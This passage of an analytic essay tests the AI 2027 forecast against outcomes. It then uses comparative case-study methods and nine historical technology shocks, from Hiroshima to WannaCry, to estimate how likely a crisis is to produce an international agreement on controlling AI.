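The tracker's score of 51 per cent for *AI 2027* means little without a comparison. State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has marked 69 of its own predictions for the year ahead and counts 33 hits (48 per cent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The two scores are close, but nobody has shown that the two sets of predictions were equally difficult. A better comparison is with people who answered the same questions. In a 2025 survey, forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81. They also expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about SWE-bench, but its revenue forecast was considerably more accurate.

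The correct predictions also overlap, because more investment buys more computing power, which improves the models, which bring in revenue and attract more investment. Ten correct predictions about this process are much weaker evidence than ten about unrelated things. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field still has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

The accurate forecasts of revenue and task length support the method behind them, which was to extend recent trends. Suppose that this accuracy was three times as likely if such trends are reliable for a year or two as if they are not. Someone who had given the method even odds should now give it 75 per cent. The same accuracy is almost no evidence of whether AI could convert factories five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 would have been about $20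 billion either way, so the odds for the wartime comparison should stay the same.

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could have extended the same trends and made the same predictions for 2025. The two sides disagree about what follows once AI does most of the research, and only evidence about that stage can favour one side over the other. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is early evidence of this kind.

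A SWE-bench score that arrives late delays the story without changing its plot, but two other misses could change it. The first is the closeness of the American companies. The story has a single American leader, which bargains with the White House, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. With several American companies level, a committee that paused one company's system would have to worry about the others as well as China. The second is the absence of a Chinese national project, since fear of DeepCent is the main argument in the story for carrying on. The theory that rivalry forces states to adopt a technology is consistent with this absence if China's leaders don't yet believe they would lose much by waiting.

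The committee's vote decides between the two endings, and no trend in computing power or revenue helps predict it. Historical evidence could help by showing how often governments have restrained a powerful technology while a rival was close behind, and what persuaded them to do it.

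## How case studies should limit a scenario: the example of international control

A planner who wants to learn how often governments restrain a powerful technology while a rival is close behind needs several cases, and a careless choice of cases can determine the answer in advance. Political scientists have developed a procedure that guards against this. A suitable claim to try it on comes from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. Suppose a scenario writer turns this argument into a dated event: a frightening incident leads rival powers to agree on control of advanced AI within three years.

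### Choosing cases without looking at the outcome

The procedure comes mainly from George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*. The method was meant partly to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy. The researcher first fixes the question and the class of events it concerns. The Cuban missile crisis, for instance, could be a case of deterrence, of crisis management or of negotiation, and each needs different facts. The researcher then asks the same general questions about every case and ignores whatever doesn't bear on them. The results of many older case studies couldn't be combined, because each author had asked different questions. George and Bennett also warn against picking cases because they are interesting or well documented.

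For the claim about AI, the questions to ask about each case are what the shock was, how long the rivals took to sign an agreement, how each side could check on the other, and whether the agreement held.

Choosing cases by their outcome does the most damage. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) illustrates the problem with an example from economics. Scholars had studied a few developing countries that grew very fast, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept workers under tight control, so many concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (illegal unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, labour control accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted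 for 7 per cent, and countries with more control grew slightly more slowly. The earlier studies had left out slow-growing countries, which repressed their workers just as often.

Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argue in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that, as a general rule, researchers should choose cases that differ in the supposed cause, without regard to the result. George and Bennett think that critics of single-case studies go too far, since one case can reveal a mechanism. But a planner who wants to estimate how often an outcome occurs needs the stricter rule.

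The supposed cause of international control here is a shock, so the list of cases has to start with shocks, including those that didn't lead to control. A list of treaties would be useless, because there is some alarming event in the years before almost any treaty. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* has an appendix of case studies, but it covers attempts at arms control, so it would miss shocks after which nobody tried.

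### Hoop tests and smoking guns

A treaty that follows a shock may have other causes. Researchers check this by process tracing, looking inside a single case for evidence that one step led to the next. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes several tests, two of which are especially useful here. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing doesn't prove it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms an explanation, though not finding any weakens it only slightly.

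The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is an example of each. If the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought about the treaty, at least one government's position must have changed after the crisis. The explanation passes this hoop test, because the Soviet Union rejected an American and British draft of a partial ban in August 1962 and accepted a similar one the next summer. The stronger claim that the crisis started the negotiations fails, because they had begun in 1958.

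The nearest thing to a smoking gun is a letter of December 1962, in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that the Cuban crisis was behind them and it was time to end nuclear tests. How much the letter proves depends on other assumptions. Leaders write such things for effect, and Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which gave him another reason to seek better relations with Washington. Collier makes the same point with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which a strange knife is strong evidence of guilt only if no innocent person would carry one.

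Newer versions of these tests, which Collier recommends in a 2019 addendum, use probabilities instead of pass or fail. Suppose a planner gives an explanation even odds. If true explanations pass a hoop test 95 per cent of the time and false ones 60 per cent, a pass raises the probability only to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. If a smoking gun would turn up 30 per cent of the time for a true explanation and 2 per cent for a false one, finding it raises the probability to 94 per cent, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 42 per cent.

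### Nine shocks since 1945

The class of events for the AI claim could be shocks since 1945 in which a powerful technology alarmed people in rival powers. Nine well-known shocks fit this description. A shock counts as a success if, within three years, the leading rivals signed a binding agreement limiting what states could do with the technology.

| Shock | First binding limit | Years between | Means of checking | Result |
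|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 18 | Each side's own instruments | Baruch Plan failed, arms race followed |
| Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 9.4 | Each side's own instruments | Long talks and a temporary pause in testing came first |
| First satellite, October 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 9.3 | Visits to bases on the Moon | Nuclear weapons stayed out of orbit |
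| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 0.8 | Each side's own instruments | Testing moved underground |
| China's first nuclear test, October 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3.7 | Inspectors in states without nuclear weapons | Few new nuclear states |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.3 | Each state's reported figures | Main ozone-destroying chemicals almost gone |
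| Chernobyl reactor accident, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 8.4 | Other states review each report | Quick deal on warning neighbours, limits much later |
| China's destruction of a satellite, January 2007 | None | Over 19 | None | Other states ran similar tests |
| WannaCry computer attack, May 2017 | None | Over 9 | None | No binding limit on such attacks |

Hiroshima was the greatest of these shocks, and it led to the most ambitious proposal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the United States came to offer the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect or license the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. But the first step was a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would give up their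 bombs only later. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. That December, ten countries voted in favour of the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

The evidence counts against blaming the plan's terms for its failure, at least for the second half of 1946. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. But if better terms would have saved the plan, both governments should have been negotiating in earnest, and the explanation does badly on this hoop test. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and carried on for propaganda, while the Soviet side wanted propaganda too, along with information about the American bomb. They call the failure overdetermined,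 meaning that it had more than enough causes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, but it required much less of the two superpowers, which kept their weapons and agreed to stop others from getting them. In 1960 Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of extracts, only nine states had them in 2023, and only three of those had acquired them since the treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty still took longer than the three-year limit, whether counted from China's test, the Cuban crisis or Hiroshima.

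The Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In an extract in the same collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares it with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which achieved far less. American officials calculated that the United States would benefit from limiting the ozone-destroying chemicals even if no other country did so, but would not benefit from limiting greenhouse gases alone.

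The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 isn't in the table because it had no clear trigger. The best candidate is the death of thousands of sheep near an American testing ground in March 1968, but the cause was apparently nerve gas, which the convention does not cover. Even if the deaths counted as a trigger, the delay would be four years. The case is still useful because it shows that rivals can agree without a shock. However, the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

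### How little nine cases fix

Two of the nine shocks, the Cuban crisis and the ozone hole, led to an agreement within three years. To turn such a count into a probability, a planner can start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the average estimate is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

A hypothetical record of two successes in eight would give an estimate of 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of about 10 to 55 per cent. The real record of two in nine gives 27 per cent, with an interval of 9 to 51 per cent, so such agreements might follow anywhere from about one shock in ten to one in two.

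Reclassifying a single case changes the estimate a lot. Five months after Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that obliged them to warn other countries of nuclear accidents. The table lists this as a failure because the convention limited nothing, but someone who thinks "control" includes a duty to report would call it a success. The ozone treaty followed a shock but may not have resulted from it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the ozone hole had little influence on the talks because scientists had not yet established its cause.

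| How the cases are classified | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table of shocks | 2 of 9 | 27% | 9–51% |
| Chernobyl counts as a success | 3 of 9 | 36% | 15–61% |
| The ozone hole counts as a failure | 1 of 9 | 18% | 4–39% |

Either change is defensible, but the first produces an estimate twice as high as the second. A planner should therefore write down definitions of "control" and "led to" before sorting the cases, and report the alternatives.

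The interval is also too narrow because it is calculated as if the cases were independent. The same two superpowers appear in most of them, and the long talks that followed the fallout of 1954 helped make the quick success of 1963 possible. The list probably also includes too many successes, since people remember a shock better if it led to a treaty. Adding three forgotten shocks that led to no agreement would lower the estimate to 21 per cent. Structured analogies, in which experts list similar cases from memory, have the same weakness. A colleague who doesn't know the claim could compile a better list from old newspapers.

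The prior also matters when there are so few cases. Suppose someone expected an agreement after one shock in ten, and held that view as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases. The nine shocks would raise this person's estimate only to 16 per cent.

### What the cases do to the scenario

The first sequences to leave out of a scenario are those with no precedent in the case studies. No rivals in the nine cases went from having no talks to signing, within three years, a treaty that let inspectors into each other's most sensitive sites. Such a sequence is still possible, and with a uniform prior the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. But a writer who wants to include it needs a reason based on AI itself.

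*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START set detailed technical limits and included sophisticated ways of verifying them. American and Soviet negotiators began work on it in 1982 and took nine years to finish.

A scenario also has to give a wider range of dates, because a first limit three years after the shock would be among the fastest outcomes on record. The rivals agreed on a first limit within three years of two of the shocks, within five years of three, and within ten years of six. The median delay was about nine years.

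The original claim also left out some steps that the cases show. Governments had already done much of the work before both quick successes. The draft treaty that the Soviet Union rejected in August 1962 was available when Khrushchev changed course. Countries had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole. Chatham House, which published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, finds more generally that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. It therefore recommends preparing treaties in advance.

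Preparation alone isn't enough. A United Nations group of experts was already discussing rules for cyberspace when WannaCry struck, and it broke up the following month without agreement. The cases also include only two quick successes, too few to prove that earlier talks are necessary. Still, a scenario in which the rivals start without preparation should explain how they make up the time.

Some of the groundwork exists for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft treaty language with a commentary. It leaves out many details, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In July 2026 Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, urged governments to use United Nations meetings in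 Geneva to begin building a global agency. But the treaty draft comes from researchers, so it is much further from signature than the test ban draft, which two of the three governments had already proposed.

The second missing step is a way to check compliance that both sides can accept. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's point that a state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but what it reveals may help a rival to attack it. The negotiators of 1963 could not agree on inspections, so they avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests, which were harder to detect from outside than tests elsewhere. Testing continued underground as a result.

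In one version of the revised scenario, American and Chinese officials have spent two years discussing limits on the largest AI training runs when an AI system causes a deadly failure of power grids in both countries. Ten months later, they sign a short agreement. It covers data centres too big to hide but not research on better methods, which neither side can monitor. A broader treaty takes most of another decade. In a second version, which seems more likely given the cases, the talks stall and the two countries sign nothing within three years.

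The first version should be given a probability range of roughly 10 to 50 per cent, assuming the incident has already happened. If the chance of such an incident by the end of 2027 were 40 per cent, the central estimate of 27 per cent would give about an 11 per cent chance of an agreement by this route by the end of 2030.

A shock can also lead to restraint without any agreement. Collier discusses Nina Tannenwald's research on the "nuclear taboo", which traces how horror at the bombing of Japan later influenced American decisions not to use nuclear weapons. A scenario writer who looked only for treaties would miss this outcome.

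### Would an "AI Hiroshima" be enough?

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, calls even the Chatham House view too optimistic. He thinks some AI disaster is more than 90 per cent likely, but that a single one probably won't bring countries together. He points out that the world took a quarter of a century to get from Hiroshima to a working Non-Proliferation Treaty.

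The nine cases support his view that a quick agreement is less likely than not, though the interval just reaches 51 per cent. But his quarter-century is a poor guide to the delay. It is longer than any delay in the table because he counts from the first nuclear shock to the date one particular treaty took effect. States reached a nuclear agreement nine months after the Cuban crisis.

Bennett argues in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* that a theory deserves a narrower scope if it fails a "most likely" case, one in which nearly everything favours the outcome it predicts. For the theory that fear alone brings agreement, 1946 comes close to being such a case. People had seen two cities destroyed, the great powers had just been allies, and leading scientists campaigned for international control. Agreement failed anyway, so fear is not enough. But 1946 is a poor test of the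 theory that rivals agree when both feel threatened, because only one of them had the bomb.

Garton Ash's reasons can be checked against the other cases. One reason is that AI lacks the logic of mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. The test ban supports him because it followed the Cuban crisis, which had threatened both superpowers. So does a study in Hatz's review, which finds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The Montreal Protocol came about differently, because the United States wanted the limits for its own benefit. Some strategists also think AI could produce a form of mutual vulnerability if each power could sabotage the other's data centres, but whether that would calm a crisis or start one is untested.

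Another reason is that competing companies are developing AI, as if there were ten Manhattan Projects at once. Private companies also made the chemicals that destroyed ozone, yet DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986, so commercial competition doesn't always prevent agreement. But DuPont could hope to sell substitutes, whereas a company that stopped training larger AI models would have no obvious replacement to sell.

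His strongest reason is that the first disaster will not affect all countries equally. The two quick successes followed dangers that the superpowers shared. After WannaCry, American and British officials blamed North Korea, and the attack became one more dispute between rivals. A scenario writer should therefore specify who suffers in the incident and whom they blame. An AI accident that harmed both China and the United States would resemble the successes more than an attack would if either country could blame it on the other.

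### When AI is too unlike the past

A difference between AI and the nuclear case matters only if it changes how a shock leads to agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe list seven differences between the technologies alone, including how hard AI's dangers are to see, and critics of the comparison would object that AI is too different for any of these cases to be a guide. But to reach an agreement, diplomats need governments that fear the same thing, can give up something without falling behind, and can tell whether the other side has kept its word.

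Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that arms control depends on its desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against the horror it inspires, and on its feasibility. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons that affects neither can be set aside. That AI is software and a bomb is metal, for example, matters only because software is easier to hide, which makes checking harder. Much of that difference would disappear if an agreement covered only large data centres, which need buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, so negotiators would have plenty of methods to adapt.

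Two differences do change the mechanism. First, AI's military value may have no limit. A country that can strike back after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so it loses little by stopping. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such limit for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress how greatly AI could amplify a state's power. If governments share that view, each will think it has more to lose by stopping, and the nuclear cases will make an agreement on AI look easier than it is.

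The second is speed. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold increase. A treaty that capped AI at today's level of ability could be obsolete before countries ratified it. Paul Scharre's history of weapons bans, also in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, suggests a partial answer. Bans on new weapons have worked better when based on a weapon's purpose than on technical limits. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, for instance, covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power.

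Speed could also have the opposite effect, by frightening governments into acting faster. We can't tell from the nine cases which effect would be stronger, because none of the technologies improved that fast. That uncertainty is a reason to widen the range in both directions.

A planner should drop a case when the step that produced its outcome has no counterpart in AI. The ozone case is the clearest candidate. The United States would have gained from limiting the chemicals even if no other country did, and that incentive is missing in AI if neither the United States nor China would gain from limiting it alone. Without the ozone case, the remaining eight cases include one success, and the estimate falls to 20 per cent.

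The planner must apply the same rule to failures, or the cases will have been chosen by outcome. If the United States and China have AI of similar strength when the incident happens, neither has the kind of monopoly that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, so the planner should drop Hiroshima too. That leaves one success in seven cases, which gives an estimate of 22 per cent with an even wider interval. A planner who kept applying the rule might have to drop every case. The scenario could still be worth writing, but its probability would then have to come entirely from an argument about AI, and the writer should say so.
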